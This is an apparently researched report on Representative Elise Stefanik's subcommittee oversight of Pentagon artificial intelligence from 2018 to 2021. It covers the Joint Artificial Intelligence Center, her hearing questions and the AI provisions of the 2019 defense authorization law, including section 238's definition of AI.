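# Elise Stefanik's Oversight of Pentagon AI, 2018–2021

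## Stefanik's subcommittee and the state of Pentagon AI in 2018

Elise Stefanik has represented New York's 21st congressional district, in the north of the state, since January 2015. From January 2017 to May 2021 she was the senior Republican on the House Armed Services subcommittee responsible for new military technology, first as its chair and later in the minority. During those years the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) made its first attempt to organize its scattered work on artificial intelligence. The main result was the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), an office set up in June 2018 to deliver AI tools and spread them across the military. Meanwhile, Congress was writing AI requirements into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defense policy. Stefanik helped draft that law and questioned the officials who ran the center.

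### What a subcommittee can and cannot do

The subcommittees of the House Armed Services Committee do most of the House's detailed work on defense policy. Under the *Rules of the Committee on Armed Services for the 115th Congress* (Congressional Record, 2017), each subcommittee may meet, hold hearings, take evidence and report to the full committee on matters the chair refers to it. Each also writes a portion of the draft NDAA, called the "subcommittee mark", which the full committee then amends and combines with the others.

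A subcommittee makes demands with legal force through its mark, where it can draft a provision that orders the Pentagon to produce a plan, put one official in charge of something or report to Congress by a fixed date. The provision becomes binding only after it makes it through the full committee, the House and negotiations with the Senate, and the president signs it. A hearing is much easier to arrange. Two members make a quorum for taking testimony, and witnesses must give the panel a written statement 48 hours ahead.

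Officials did not always meet that deadline. At a full House Armed Services Committee hearing on April 17, 2018, the chair, Mac Thornberry of Texas, told a senior Pentagon official that nobody had read his statement because it had only arrived that morning, but the hearing went ahead (transcript published as *Promoting DOD's Culture of Innovation*, 2019).

The main power the subcommittee lacks is control over appropriations. The House put all appropriations under its Appropriations Committee on July 1, 1920, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Report on the Activities of the Committee on Armed Services* (2018), and they have stayed there. The NDAA authorizes spending, but a separate appropriations law has to provide the money. A subcommittee also doesn't run programs, hire their managers or choose their contractors. It can compel testimony only with a majority vote and the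 agreement of the full committee's chair, and enforcing a subpoena is up to the whole House.

Thornberry's full committee also kept exclusive jurisdiction over acquisition policy and "the organization and reform of the Department of Defense". Stefanik's subcommittee had jurisdiction over science and technology programs and information technology programs, so it could examine what the Pentagon's AI offices did. The rules didn't prevent her from asking which official those offices answered to, but only the full committee had formal authority over that reporting structure.

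The subcommittee chair's main advantage is control of the agenda. The chair picks the subject and date of each hearing, calls up legislation, recognizes members to speak and decides whether they get another round of questions after their first five minutes. Apart from the chair, only a majority of the panel can force a bill onto the agenda. The chair must consult the ranking member, the senior member of the minority party, on dates. The ranking member can also veto a few departures from routine, such as a hearing on less than a week's notice or a change in the order of questioning. Both leaders are exempt from the five-minute limit on addressing the panel. A chair who becomes ranking member can therefore still question witnesses but no longer chooses the subject of the hearing.

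### Stefanik, Langevin and the three panels

Stefanik became chair of the Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Capabilities in January 2017. Thornberry announced the subcommittee leaders on January 11 (House Armed Services Committee news list, 2017), and the committee formally set up the subcommittees the next day. *Stefanik Selected as Chair of House Armed Services Subcommittee* (Office of Congresswoman Elise Stefanik) listed counterterrorism, weapons of mass destruction, special operations forces, information technology and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, as part of the subcommittee's remit. AI was not on that list or in the committee's rules, but it fell under science and technology. The subcommittee met 36 times over the two years, more than any other Armed Services subcommittee, but those meetings had to cover its whole remit.

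James Langevin, a Democrat from Rhode Island, was the ranking member while Stefanik chaired the subcommittee. After Democrats won the House in the November 2018 elections, Langevin became chair in January 2019 and Stefanik became ranking member. The subcommittee also took on military and national intelligence and was renamed the Subcommittee on Intelligence and Emerging Threats and Capabilities. The House Armed Services Committee's *About the Subcommittee* describes its jurisdiction.

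In February 2021 the committee split that panel's work between two new subcommittees, MeriTalk's *Cyber Committee Rosters for 117th Congress* reported. Intelligence and special operations went to a subcommittee under Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat. Technology went to the Subcommittee on Cyber, Innovative Technologies, and Information Systems, again under Langevin. He and Adam Smith, the Washington Democrat who had chaired the full committee since 2019, set out its jurisdiction in the House Armed Services Committee's *Smith, Langevin Announce New Subcommittee for the 117th Congress*, with "Artificial Intelligence Policy and Programs" now a separate item. Stefanik became the technology subcommittee's ranking Republican the same month, according to the Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Stefanik named to two Armed Services subcommittees* (2021).

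She held that post for little more than three months. On May 14, 2021, House Republicans elected her to replace Liz Cheney as conference chair, a party leadership job. Shortly afterward Mike Rogers of Alabama, by then the senior Republican on Armed Services, gave the subcommittee seat to Jim Banks of Indiana. Inside Defense reported the change, as did Nextgov's *Quick Hits* (2021) that May.

| Years | House subcommittee | Chair | Ranking member |
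|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2018 | Emerging Threats and Capabilities | Stefanik | Langevin |
| 2019–2020 | Intelligence and Emerging Threats and Capabilities | Langevin | Stefanik |
| 2021 | Cyber, Innovative Technologies, and Information Systems | Langevin | Stefanik until May, then Banks |

The Senate Armed Services Committee also had a Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Capabilities, which is easy to confuse with Stefanik's. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, chaired it in 2018 and 2019, and it often called the same witnesses. It heard the Pentagon's technology chief on April 18, 2018, one day after that official had appeared before the full House committee (Senate Armed Services Committee, *Accelerating New Technologies to Meet Emerging Threats*, 2018). In March 2019 it held its own hearing on military AI (Senate Armed Services Committee, *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives Within the Department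 of Defense*, 2021). Stefanik had no role in either hearing.

### Pentagon AI when she took the chair

Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI project, began about three months into Stefanik's term. On April 26, 2017, Deputy Secretary of Defense Bob Work signed the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). Work wrote that the department had taken only "tentative steps" in AI and had to "move much faster". Maven's team used AI to analyze surveillance video, and Google was one of its contractors.

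Google's part became a public dispute in 2018, when employees objected that the military could use the company's AI to pick targets for lethal drone strikes. Google decided to withdraw from the contract. Work, who had left office by then, answered that the same analysis could save lives by stopping attacks or preventing American strikes that would harm bystanders. Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018) put the initial contract at $9 million, though Google had expected it to reach $250 million eventually.

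The Pentagon regarded Maven as a success and a model. In *Department of Defense's Artificial Intelligence Structure, Investments, and Applications*, Chief Information Officer Dana Deasy (2018) called it the department's "AI pathfinder" and credited it with producing a first set of data, tools and infrastructure, along with templates for buying and testing AI that other projects could copy. Deasy was about to take over the project, so his assessment is probably somewhat generous.

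DARPA's work was older and longer-term. The agency had funded AI research since the early 1960s. In March 2019, its deputy director, Peter Highnam, told members of the Senate Armed Services Committee that more than 24 programs were trying to advance AI itself and more than 55 others used it for other purposes, such as finding and patching security flaws in software. DARPA had also committed $2 billion to a campaign called AI Next.

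Highnam acknowledged that the existing technology was fragile. He showed the senators two pictures of a panda that a person could not tell apart. Researchers had added a pattern of digital noise to the second, which led a highly trained image classifier to label it a gibbon with high certainty. In another example, a small sticker on a stop sign made a trained system classify it as a speed limit sign. DARPA wanted the next generation of systems to reason in context and explain their conclusions, because Highnam did not think soldiers would trust them otherwise.

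Beyond Maven and DARPA, even the people in charge lacked a clear picture of the Pentagon's AI work. "I was told that we have 592 separate AI-related projects," Michael Griffin, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, told the House Armed Services Committee in April 2018, according to MeriTalk. He wanted "some focus" brought to them. Griffin was repeating a figure he had been given, and it didn't show how large the projects were or how many did the same thing. Nearly a year later, Ernst still spoke of "hundreds of disparate AI efforts".

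The services were starting their own projects. By December 2018 an Army AI task force was working on ways to predict when equipment would need maintenance. Special Operations Command and the Air Force were using data to keep more of their equipment available, in partnership with the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that works with commercial technology firms.

Two senior officials could plausibly claim to lead this work. One was Griffin, the Pentagon's chief technology official, whose office included DARPA. Congress had created his post two years earlier by splitting up an office that handled both acquisition and technology, and he had held it for eight weeks when he testified on April 17, 2018. Rogers asked how the "broad and sweeping powers" of the new job were working out. Griffin replied that they were mostly powers "to offer advice", according to the House Armed Services Committee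 transcript. He said he had little authority to direct others and was left with "the power to persuade".

Deasy, the Chief Information Officer, had a different sort of claim. He had come from the same job at JPMorgan Chase and was responsible for the Pentagon's networks, cybersecurity and communications. Machine learning needs large amounts of usable data and the computing power to process it, and the department was short of both. Larry Lewis, an analyst at the research organization CNA, told Breaking Defense that the military did not keep all the surveillance data it collected and often stored the rest in formats that were hard for learning software to use. On that view, the immediate obstacle was the state of the data, which was closer to Deasy's work than to Griffin's.

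### How the JAIC came about

In October 2016, the Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside advisers to the Pentagon's leaders, recommended "a centralized, focused, well-resourced organization" for applied AI research, according to GovAI's *JAIC*. On April 12, 2018, Defense Secretary Jim Mattis told the House Armed Services Committee that the department was considering a joint office to bring its AI efforts together, according to Defense Daily's *DoD May Form Joint Office On Artificial Intelligence*. Five days later, Eric Schmidt, the board's chairman and a former head of Google, told the same committee that the AI center seemed to have the most traction of all the board's proposals.

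In April, the JAIC looked like Griffin's project. FedScoop's *Pentagon launching joint office focused on artificial intelligence* reported him saying that month that his office was creating it. But when Deputy Secretary Patrick Shanahan, Work's successor, signed the founding memo on June 27, 2018, he gave the center to Deasy. Griffin would "continue to promote" new AI technology but had no clear role in the JAIC. Lewis expected that the Pentagon would have to work out Griffin's role over time.

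Shanahan wanted the center to speed up the delivery of AI tools, widen their effect across the department and coordinate existing work, as quoted in the National Law Review's *Covington Artificial Intelligence Update* (2018). Deasy had 30 days to propose a list of "National Mission Initiatives", large projects involving more than one military service, and the JAIC was to launch the first ones within 90 days. Maven would be the first. The memo also called for common standards, shared data and reusable tools, and its opening paragraph paired "boldness and alacrity" with a commitment to military ethics and AI safety.

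The JAIC had little authority over the rest of the Pentagon. The services had to coordinate with Deasy on any AI initiative costing more than $15 million a year, but they kept full control of smaller ones. In December, Deasy told Stefanik's subcommittee that the JAIC would control neither the execution of the services' projects nor their funding, a narrower role than the oversight of almost all military AI that early press coverage had described. The JAIC could press the services to use common tools, data practices and testing methods. Under Deasy's division of work with Griffin, the JAIC would put AI to use in the near term, while Research and Engineering worked on longer-range technology.

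The center had funding problems from the start because Shanahan's memo came late in the budget cycle. Its 2019 funds required a change to appropriations bills that were already moving through Congress and that the Armed Services Committee did not control.

Deputy Defense Secretary Shanahan ordered the creation of the JAIC in a memo on June 27, 2018, 47 days before President Trump signed the fiscal 2019 NDAA on August 13. Accounts of this period often conflate the two, partly because they were moving at the same time, but the law did not create the center. The House had passed its version of the bill on May 24 and the Senate its own on June 18, and on the day of the memo Thornberry asked the House to open negotiations with the Senate over the final text. Pentagon officials could therefore have seen where Congress was heading, and the dates alone do not rule out some influence, but the proposal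 for the center came from the Pentagon's own advisory board.

The law and the JAIC also had similar aims. Section 238 of the NDAA ordered a coordinated Pentagon AI effort and a strategic plan, and Deasy later said that the JAIC's founding had "dovetailed" with it. Two weeks after the signing, *New defense policy a reminder that US is not alone* (2018), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, already treated the JAIC as a separate and "newly established" body whose purposes matched the section's. The new AI body the law created was the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an independent advisory group.

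## What Stefanik asked in hearings and what witnesses answered

At five hearings between January 2018 and March 2021, Stefanik asked witnesses about AI, mostly about China, data, talent and how the Pentagon organized its work. Witnesses tended to answer with plans and general principles. They usually didn't give numbers or dates, even for questions they could have answered that way, such as how far ahead the United States was or how the JAIC was absorbing existing projects.

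### China's technology, January 2018

The first of these hearings was on January 9, 2018, more than five months before the Pentagon set up the JAIC. Three analysts from Washington think tanks testified: Dean Cheng of the Heritage Foundation, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security and William Carter of the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Their testimony is in the House Armed Services Committee's *China's Pursuit of Emerging and Exponential Technologies* (2019).

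Stefanik argued in her opening statement that China was quickly closing its technology gaps and buying up what she called enabling commodities, especially data. She said that if trends continued, China would hold roughly 30 percent of the world's data by 2030, the year by which Beijing also planned to dominate AI. She didn't think the outcome was settled. She said the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering had to be the "prime mover" of change in the Pentagon, directing the services and laboratories and guiding newer groups such as the Project Maven team. Griffin was still waiting for confirmation to that job. In June the Pentagon gave the JAIC to the Chief Information Officer instead, and Stefanik did not ask why at either of her later hearings with him.

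Her main question was how an open society competes with a state that can enlist its companies and universities in a national plan. She also wanted to know what policymakers should do to make a "moonshot goal" possible. The three witnesses gave quite different answers:

- Cheng didn't want to copy China. He pointed to President Eisenhower, who in his account answered the Soviet Union with tax policy and other incentives for private firms rather than central direction.
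- Scharre put people first. He wanted better education at home and more foreign researchers who came and stayed, along with tighter controls on some technology exports and foreign investments. He also wanted the Pentagon to remove rules that kept commercial technology firms from working with it.
- Carter thought Americans overrated freedom as a source of innovation, since the Soviet Union had innovated in space without it. The government also had to create markets. If it settled who was liable for accidents involving self-driving cars, for example, companies would invest more in them, and the military could use what they learned.

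None of the witnesses named a moonshot goal or said what one would cost. The spending figures members used did not help much either. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat sitting in as a guest, compared almost $150 billion of planned Chinese AI funding over five years with about $1 billion from the US government. Langevin asked whether such comparisons were like for like, and Carter conceded that they were not strictly comparable. In December Stefanik quoted an article that gave $150 billion as the value China wanted its whole AI sector to reach by 2030, rather than as government funding.

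Khanna also asked about creating an AI center inside the Pentagon. Cheng expected the center to become another bureaucracy, stuck with the same purchasing rules everyone was complaining about, and preferred prize competitions. Scharre and Carter favored a center if its main job was to bring in technology from private companies.

In her second round, Stefanik asked what the growth in data meant, particularly for intelligence agencies. Scharre said that China could draw on hundreds of millions of internet users for training data, but he said little about the agencies. Carter later offered a partial rebuttal to the 30 percent figure, saying that American companies operated worldwide and had a large advantage in the other 70 percent.

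Langevin, rather than Stefanik, led the exchange on autonomous weapons. He asked Scharre, who had worked on the subject at the Pentagon, whether missing policy and doctrine were holding back investment, and what remained to be done. Scharre replied that the department had ad hoc policies for a few technologies, including autonomous weapons, but no general process for new ones. He thought the biggest gap was in human enhancement, such as drugs to improve performance, where no official body could approve either research or use. His answer left open whether the existing policy on autonomous weapons was slowing investment or needed to change.

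### Pentagon AI, December 2018

In June 2018 the subcommittee held a closed roundtable with industry on how the Pentagon could use commercial and in-house AI. On December 11, Langevin recalled telling participants that he had serious concerns about a "disjointed, ad hoc approach" to the department's AI policies, strategies and programs. By then the JAIC existed, and he thought the Pentagon had made some progress.

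At the December hearing, Stefanik could question the people in charge: Deasy, whose office ran the JAIC, and Lisa Porter, Griffin's deputy in Research and Engineering.

Stefanik began by saying she kept reading headlines that predicted America's defeat in AI. She asked, "Are we falling behind already?" and, if so, how far behind the country was and how it could jump-start its efforts. Porter answered that the United States was ahead but in danger of losing its lead. Stefanik interrupted to ask how Porter measured that.

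Porter judged the U.S. position by its talent, particularly in universities. She said even the Chinese saw the United States, together with Britain and Canada, as having quite a lead. She credited decades of funding from DARPA and the National Science Foundation, which had continued when others lost interest in AI, and a private sector that quickly turned research into products. She gave no figures and did not estimate the size of the lead. A lead in academic talent is also fairly weak evidence that the military was ahead, because the Pentagon still had to get the technology into use. Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, raised that problem later in the hearing, saying that commercial technology was often two or three years out of date, if not more, by the time the department fielded it. Porter acknowledged that she and Deasy had not solved this.

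Stefanik then asked for solutions, rather than more challenges, in what she called the "race for data." Porter described Chinese workplaces where people labeled data for machines to learn from. She thought the United States needed algorithms that learned from less data, rather than trying to win by labeling more, and said DARPA was already funding some. Its AI Exploration program had made 16 awards of about $1 million each for building knowledge of physics into machine learning so that it needed fewer examples. The agency made those awards within 90 days of announcing the topic.

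This was the most concrete answer Stefanik got that day, although it concerned research that had only just started. Langevin got a less concrete answer about the data the Pentagon already held. He asked Deasy how the department made sure it owned the data it collected. Deasy talked about formats and standards, and Langevin told him he hadn't answered the question. Deasy then said it was too early and that the JAIC would work through ownership case by case.

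Porter was more specific about what was wrong with the technology. Her opening statement listed these weaknesses:

- Systems built for commercial use may do badly at military tasks, so each use needs its own measure of performance.
- Training takes enormous amounts of data, which people have to prepare by hand.
- A system trained on one kind of data usually does worse on another. Software that learned from internet photos will generally underperform on drone or satellite images.
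- Current systems cannot explain what they do.
- They need a lot of processing power, which the military would have to supply on the battlefield.
- Adversaries can fool them.

Porter returned to the last problem on her list when Marc Veasey, a Texas Democrat, asked what DARPA's AI Next campaign would pay for. She gave the example of a stop sign that was misread after a team at Berkeley put tape on it. Highnam also used a misread stop sign as an example in the Senate a few months later. Porter said that people were publishing such tricks almost daily, and that the Pentagon had to get much better at preventing them if it was going to use AI where the stakes were high. Veasey asked whether the money, about $400 million a year, was enough to stay ahead of China. Porter called it reasonable and added that how DARPA spent it mattered too. Stefanik took up only the data problem from Porter's list.

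Deasy said the JAIC had about 30 people, military and civilian, including 10 skilled specialists whom the services had recently sent. He planned to pair those 10 with experienced data scientists and eventually send them back to spread what they had learned. Two weeks before the hearing, he had told an audience from 380 companies and academic institutions that the center was open for business. In a written answer after the hearing, he said the Pentagon as a whole needed several thousand people with AI skills.

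In the second round, Stefanik said an earlier witness, who she believed was Shanahan, had spoken of hundreds of existing projects across the department. She asked how Deasy would integrate them into the JAIC, how that was going, and which project was the best example to learn from.

Deasy first said that some of the projects were closer to business analytics than to machine learning. He then said the JAIC would reduce duplication of tools and methods, giving the example of software that predicts when aircraft and ships need maintenance, which the Defense Innovation Unit had found on the commercial market and was now handing over. His point about definitions was fair, but he didn't say how many projects would meet a stricter one. Stefanik moved on without getting a schedule for integrating the projects or learning whether he had started.

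The hearing ended after one hour because of House votes. Stefanik invited members who had not had a second turn to send written questions. The published transcript contains only one set, from Rick Larsen, a Washington Democrat, about education and recruits.

### The same question in February 2019

Stefanik pressed harder once she was ranking member. On February 26, 2019, Deasy returned for a hearing on information technology, which the House Armed Services Committee's *Department of Defense Information Technology, Cybersecurity, and Information Assurance* (2019) covers in full. Stefanik asked for an update on the JAIC's first two large projects. One would predict engine wear in Black Hawk helicopters, where desert sand turns to glass inside the engine, and the other would use aerial imagery to map wildfires and floods.

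Stefanik called this scope "quite limited" compared with China's investment. Deasy agreed that two projects would not be enough but thought starting both in about 60 days was impressive. She then repeated her December question, and this time he said bluntly that there was "not a significant amount going on" inside the JAIC to integrate the individual projects. Integration would have to wait for a shared cloud computing system that the Pentagon had not yet built. Stefanik replied that she understood the need for a cloud but was concerned about a joint center that failed to integrate the department's other AI work, and that she would keep asking about it.

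This was probably her most productive exchange with Deasy, because he moved from a vague assurance to an admission, but it still produced no reliable count. Deasy said a little later that he was "not ignoring 300", but members had spent much of the hearing on more than 300 cloud computing projects, so he may have been confusing the two. She also asked how he was separating real AI projects in the 2020 budget request from those that merely used the label. He said his office was working on categories with the services, and gave no dollar figure.

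### The AI Commission, 2020 and 2021

Members of the AI Commission, including its chairman, Eric Schmidt, and vice chairman, Bob Work, testified on September 17, 2020. In the House Armed Services Committee's *Interim Review of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Effort* (2021), Stefanik sounds much more excited about the technology than she had two years before. A few weeks before the hearing, an algorithm from a small Maryland company had beaten an experienced Air Force pilot in a simulated dogfight at DARPA's AlphaDogfight event. She called it a decisive victory for AI and cited a second demonstration, in which a system using AI helped a high-speed projectile shoot down a cruise missile. A simulator leaves out much of the difficulty of real combat flying, so the dogfight was better evidence of fast progress than of a usable weapon.

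She also said that policy was equally important, and that standards, ethical principles, accountability and an "appropriate level of human oversight" would decide whether Americans trusted the military's use of AI. This was her clearest statement on ethics at any of the five hearings. She didn't say what level of oversight was appropriate or ask the commissioners.

Her one question was again about data, but it was narrower and better informed than in 2018. She said the Pentagon classified or restricted much of its own data, while companies worried about losing rights to theirs, and she asked how the commission would reduce those obstacles.

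Schmidt wanted a broad exemption that would let researchers use government data, with safeguards for privacy and safety. He also thought intelligence agencies would make an enormous number of discoveries if they joined their databases. Work said the officer in charge of Project Maven had told him the project couldn't go ahead because the video needed to train the algorithms was all classified as secret. Work asked what declassifying it would involve, and it turned out to be easy and to reveal no secrets. He concluded that the JAIC and the Pentagon's chief data officer should have the authority to declassify training data themselves.

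Work's proposal was specific enough to put into law. But one good experience with surveillance video doesn't show that other data would be equally safe to release, and neither man addressed the part of her question about companies. Stefanik yielded after Work's answer and had not returned when the second round began. Langevin had expected votes during the hearing and decided to continue through them.

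Schmidt also said Work would tell members that they did not want weapons that fire without human intervention, and that the military had "a rule of human in the loop for that reason". Nobody at the hearing challenged this claim, but the relevant policy, Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012, contains no such rule. It requires that weapon designs let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which can mean a person approving each shot but doesn't have to. The directive allows weapons that select and attack targets on their own once someone has activated them, and it requires senior officials to review most new ones. The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023 and kept the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment".

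The commission's final report was the subject of a joint hearing with a House Oversight subcommittee on March 12, 2021. Stefanik's opening statement, in the House Armed Services Committee's *Final Recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), was the most urgent of the five. She concluded from the report that China would overtake the United States within a decade unless Washington fixed its organization and investment by 2025. She said the Pentagon therefore had to be willing to take risks, and Congress should support it when it did.

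Stefanik's questions were about training people to work for the government. The commission had proposed a Digital Service Academy, a tuition-free university whose graduates would owe the government five years of work. Stefanik asked how to set it up and what obstacles it faced. Commissioner Mignon Clyburn said that skeptics asked about the cost and whether the country needed another service academy. She admitted that it would not be cheap and that the first class would take up to seven years to graduate.

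Stefanik noticed that the seven-year timetable ran well past the 2025 deadline. Clyburn proposed stopgaps, including more scholarships, a career track that would let specialists keep working on AI and still get promoted, and a civilian reserve whose members would serve at least 38 days a year. Work later added that the military already employed many good programmers and mainly needed to find them. These ideas were sensible, but neither commissioner estimated how much of the shortage they would fill by 2025.

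### The risks she raised and the ones others raised

Stefanik worried throughout that the United States would adopt AI too slowly and lose to China. In 2018 she connected this danger mainly to data and to the Pentagon's scattered projects. By 2020 and 2021 she had added a shortage of skilled people and the possibility that the public would not trust military AI. But she mentioned oversight and ethics only in her opening statement, and from 2018 to 2020 she didn't ask a witness about an AI system failing, behaving unpredictably or harming the wrong people.

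Others did raise those subjects. In January 2018 Scharre warned of safety and control problems in the most advanced systems. If airports used AI to scan luggage, he said, someone might trick it and sneak a bomb through. At the same hearing Langevin recalled hearing Elon Musk call AI the biggest existential threat to humanity, and asked how to make sure that other countries developed it responsibly. According to the House Armed Services Committee transcript, the witnesses replied with advice on international rule-making, science education and alliances, but none of them addressed the existential threat.

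In September 2020, Anthony Brown, a Maryland Democrat, cited a government study in which facial recognition was 10 to 100 times more likely to misidentify African American and Asian faces than white ones. He was particularly worried about bias in software that helps choose targets. Schmidt agreed that the problem was real, and Clyburn said that an AI product had once failed to detect her face. The commissioners proposed more testing and more diverse development teams but didn't say what error rate would be acceptable in a weapon.

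Langevin asked that day about rivals who might not adopt American safeguards. Schmidt said he knew of no technical way to stop China from misusing technology it already had. Work was more hopeful and pointed to a meeting the JAIC hosted that week, where 100 officials from 13 democracies discussed the ethical use of military AI. In March 2021 the leaders of the Oversight subcommittee raised risks to Americans. Stephen Lynch, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted oversight that protected civil liberties, while Glenn Grothman, a Wisconsin Republican, worried about privacy and about systems that flag the wrong people.

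## The AI provisions of the defense laws for 2019 to 2021

In the spring of 2018, the House and Senate had different ideas about how to organize the Pentagon's AI work. Stefanik's subcommittee proposed a permanent council of senior officials under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The Senate wanted the Defense Secretary to choose one senior official and give that person a long list of duties. The Senate's design became section 238 of the fiscal 2019 NDAA, with several additions from the House.

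### A council or a coordinator

The House Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Capabilities proposed the council in section 921 of its mark, *H.R. 5515—FY19 National Defense Authorization Bill*. The council would have brought together the department's AI activities and kept improving the procedures for developing, buying and maintaining the technology. Griffin or his designee would have led it, and the other members would have included the heads of acquisition, budget, personnel and intelligence, the Pentagon's top lawyer, the director of DARPA and the head of each military service.

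This design put the people who controlled money, contracts and hiring on one council. That would have been useful to Griffin, who had complained of having only the power to persuade. But section 921 didn't let him overrule the other members. It also gave the council no budget and didn't require it to report to Congress. The section didn't list the Chief Information Officer as a member, although Griffin could have added him. About eight weeks after the date on the mark's text, Shanahan put that official in charge of the JAIC.

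Section 226 of the U.S. Senate's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019* (2018) gave the Secretary 180 days to name an official with "principal responsibility" for coordinating AI development and demonstration. The official would write a strategic plan and, within a year of enactment, send Congress a study of AI's future in the military. But many of the official's duties would apply only "to the degree practicable", and the Secretary would decide how much the official could see of the services' programs.

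The Senate's version was probably more useful for a committee trying to check on progress. Members would know whom to call as a witness and could ask for the plan and the study. With a council of a dozen or so officials, each could plausibly say that someone else was responsible for the next step.

### How the two became section 238

Negotiators from the two chambers filed their first report on July 23, 2018, and a corrected one two days later, according to the Congressional Research Service (2018). By then the JAIC had existed for about four weeks. According to the explanatory statement published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2018), the House accepted the Senate's section 226 with an amendment that added guidance on governance and oversight, defined AI and changed the deadlines. The House also gave up section 921, and the negotiators pointed to the AI governance provisions elsewhere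 in the law.

Section 238 keeps the council's purpose, however. It requires the designated official to regularly convene officials from across the department, for purposes that follow section 921 almost word for word. But it doesn't name a council, specify its members or require Research and Engineering to run it.

| | House mark | Senate bill | Section 238 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | Official chosen by the Secretary | Official chosen by the Secretary |
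| Time to name the leader | Not needed | 180 days | One year |
| Meetings of senior officials | Permanent council | Not required | Required, with no fixed membership |
| Strategic plan | No | Yes | Yes |
| Study for Congress | In a separate section | Yes | Yes |
| Ethical and legal policy | No | Yes | Yes |
| Definition of AI | In a separate section | No | Yes |

The negotiators' statement describes the Senate provisions as giving the coordinating job to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, but the text of section 226 leaves the choice to the Secretary of Defense, as does the enacted section 238.

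The Senate had proposed, in section 901, to let the Under Secretary direct the military services on four priority emerging technologies. The negotiators dropped this as well, noting that the Secretary could already delegate such authority. Griffin got neither the House's council nor the Senate's stronger powers. A law that put him in charge would have fit poorly with Shanahan's decision to give the JAIC to Deasy. That may have influenced the outcome, but the negotiators didn't give it as a reason.

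### What section 238 requires

Section 238 ordered the Secretary to set up activities to coordinate the department's efforts to develop AI and put it into operational use. The Secretary had until August 13, 2019, a year after enactment, to name the senior official. The Senate had proposed allowing six months for the appointment and a year for the study this official was to complete.

The official's strategic plan has to include a roadmap for developing and fielding AI, and a way to keep evaluating useful technology from inside and outside the department. Most of the other duties came from the Senate text:

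- Use flexibility in personnel rules and other regulations to get AI into service faster.
- Work with companies, universities and nonprofit research institutions.
- Help the services set requirements that address their most serious gaps.
- Assess threats from other countries' AI.
- Make sure the laboratories and test ranges have the staff and capabilities they need.
- Write classification guidance for AI activities.
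- Check that the services' AI programs match the department's priorities.

The classification duty only calls for guidance, so it stops short of the power to declassify training data that Work proposed in 2020.

The official also has to work with others on "appropriate ethical, legal, and other policies" for developing AI and using it in operations. This requirement came from the Senate, and the AI sections of Stefanik's mark had nothing like it. Section 238 doesn't specify what the policies should contain, how much human control they should require, or when they are due.

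The House had more influence on the study. The Senate had asked for a review of advances in AI and recommendations on how to organize the department. The enacted version also covers the Pentagon's competitiveness, data standards and ways to "educate, recruit, and retain leading talent", a phrase the Center for a New American Security highlighted in its August 2018 summary. Stefanik's mark had included similar subjects in a separate Pentagon review.

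Another Senate provision, enacted as section 247, required the Defense Intelligence Agency to compare American capabilities in AI and other technologies with those of adversaries. The Senate's draft specified comparisons of spending, research quality, workforce and timelines for deployment. Stefanik sought much the same comparison from Porter that December but didn't get it.

### The definition of AI

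The clearest contribution from Stefanik's mark is subsection (g), the definition. The Senate bill had none. The five parts of the enacted definition match those in the mark almost exactly. "Artificial intelligence" includes:

1. A system that works in varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight, or that learns from experience and gets better with data.
2. A system that solves tasks requiring human-like abilities, such as perception, planning, communication or physical action.
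3. A system designed to think or act like a human, including neural networks.
4. A set of techniques, including machine learning, designed to approximate a cognitive task.
5. A system designed to act rationally, such as a software agent or robot that pursues goals.

The definition in the subcommittee's mark takes most of its language from two companion bills introduced on December 12, 2017, by John Delaney, a Maryland Democrat, in the House and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, in the Senate. The Congressional Research Service (2018) pointed to the bills' proposed definition in April 2018. Stefanik's panel deserves credit for getting it into law.

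A system needs to fit only one of the definition's five parts, and the word "includes" leaves room for others. Adams, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Technologies of our Time*, see some advantages in this breadth. New techniques will probably fit somewhere, and one official can oversee very different kinds of projects without arguing about which ones count as AI. But they warn that the fourth part could cover basic statistical models or conventional rule-based software. The definition doesn't say how much human oversight is "significant", or how closely a technique has to approximate a cognitive task. An office could therefore relabel ordinary software as AI to attract money.

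In February 2019, Stefanik asked Deasy which projects were really AI. The definition of AI from her mark was law by then, but it was too broad to identify them.

Adams and colleagues also ask whether the definition, which predates today's large language models, fits them well. This seems a smaller problem, because language models are neural networks trained by machine learning, and the definition mentions both.

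Section 238 applies the definition only to its own provisions, but later laws and policies have adopted it by reference. Congress did so in the AI in Government Act of 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, as did President Trump in a December 2020 executive order on trustworthy AI in federal agencies. The White House budget office used it in its March 2024 rules for agencies' use of AI and in the April 2025 rules that replaced them. The 2024 rules narrowed it somewhat by excluding systems whose behavior follows only from rules that people wrote.

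In January 2021, the fiscal 2021 NDAA introduced a competing legal definition of AI through the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act. The act defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to pursue objectives set by humans. This closely follows a definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly wealthy countries.

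Adams and colleagues find that many executive orders under both Biden and Trump use the newer definition, while section 238's is the one lawmakers most often adopt unchanged. The same policy can involve both. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI used the newer definition, and the budget office's rules for carrying it out used section 238's. Adams and colleagues also credit the section 238 definition with the creation of the JAIC, but that can't be right, because the center came first.

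### Stefanik's commission

On March 20, 2018, Stefanik introduced H.R. 5356, a bill to create an independent commission on AI and national security. The commission was her own proposal, and she has a stronger claim to credit for it than for any other part of the fiscal 2019 law.

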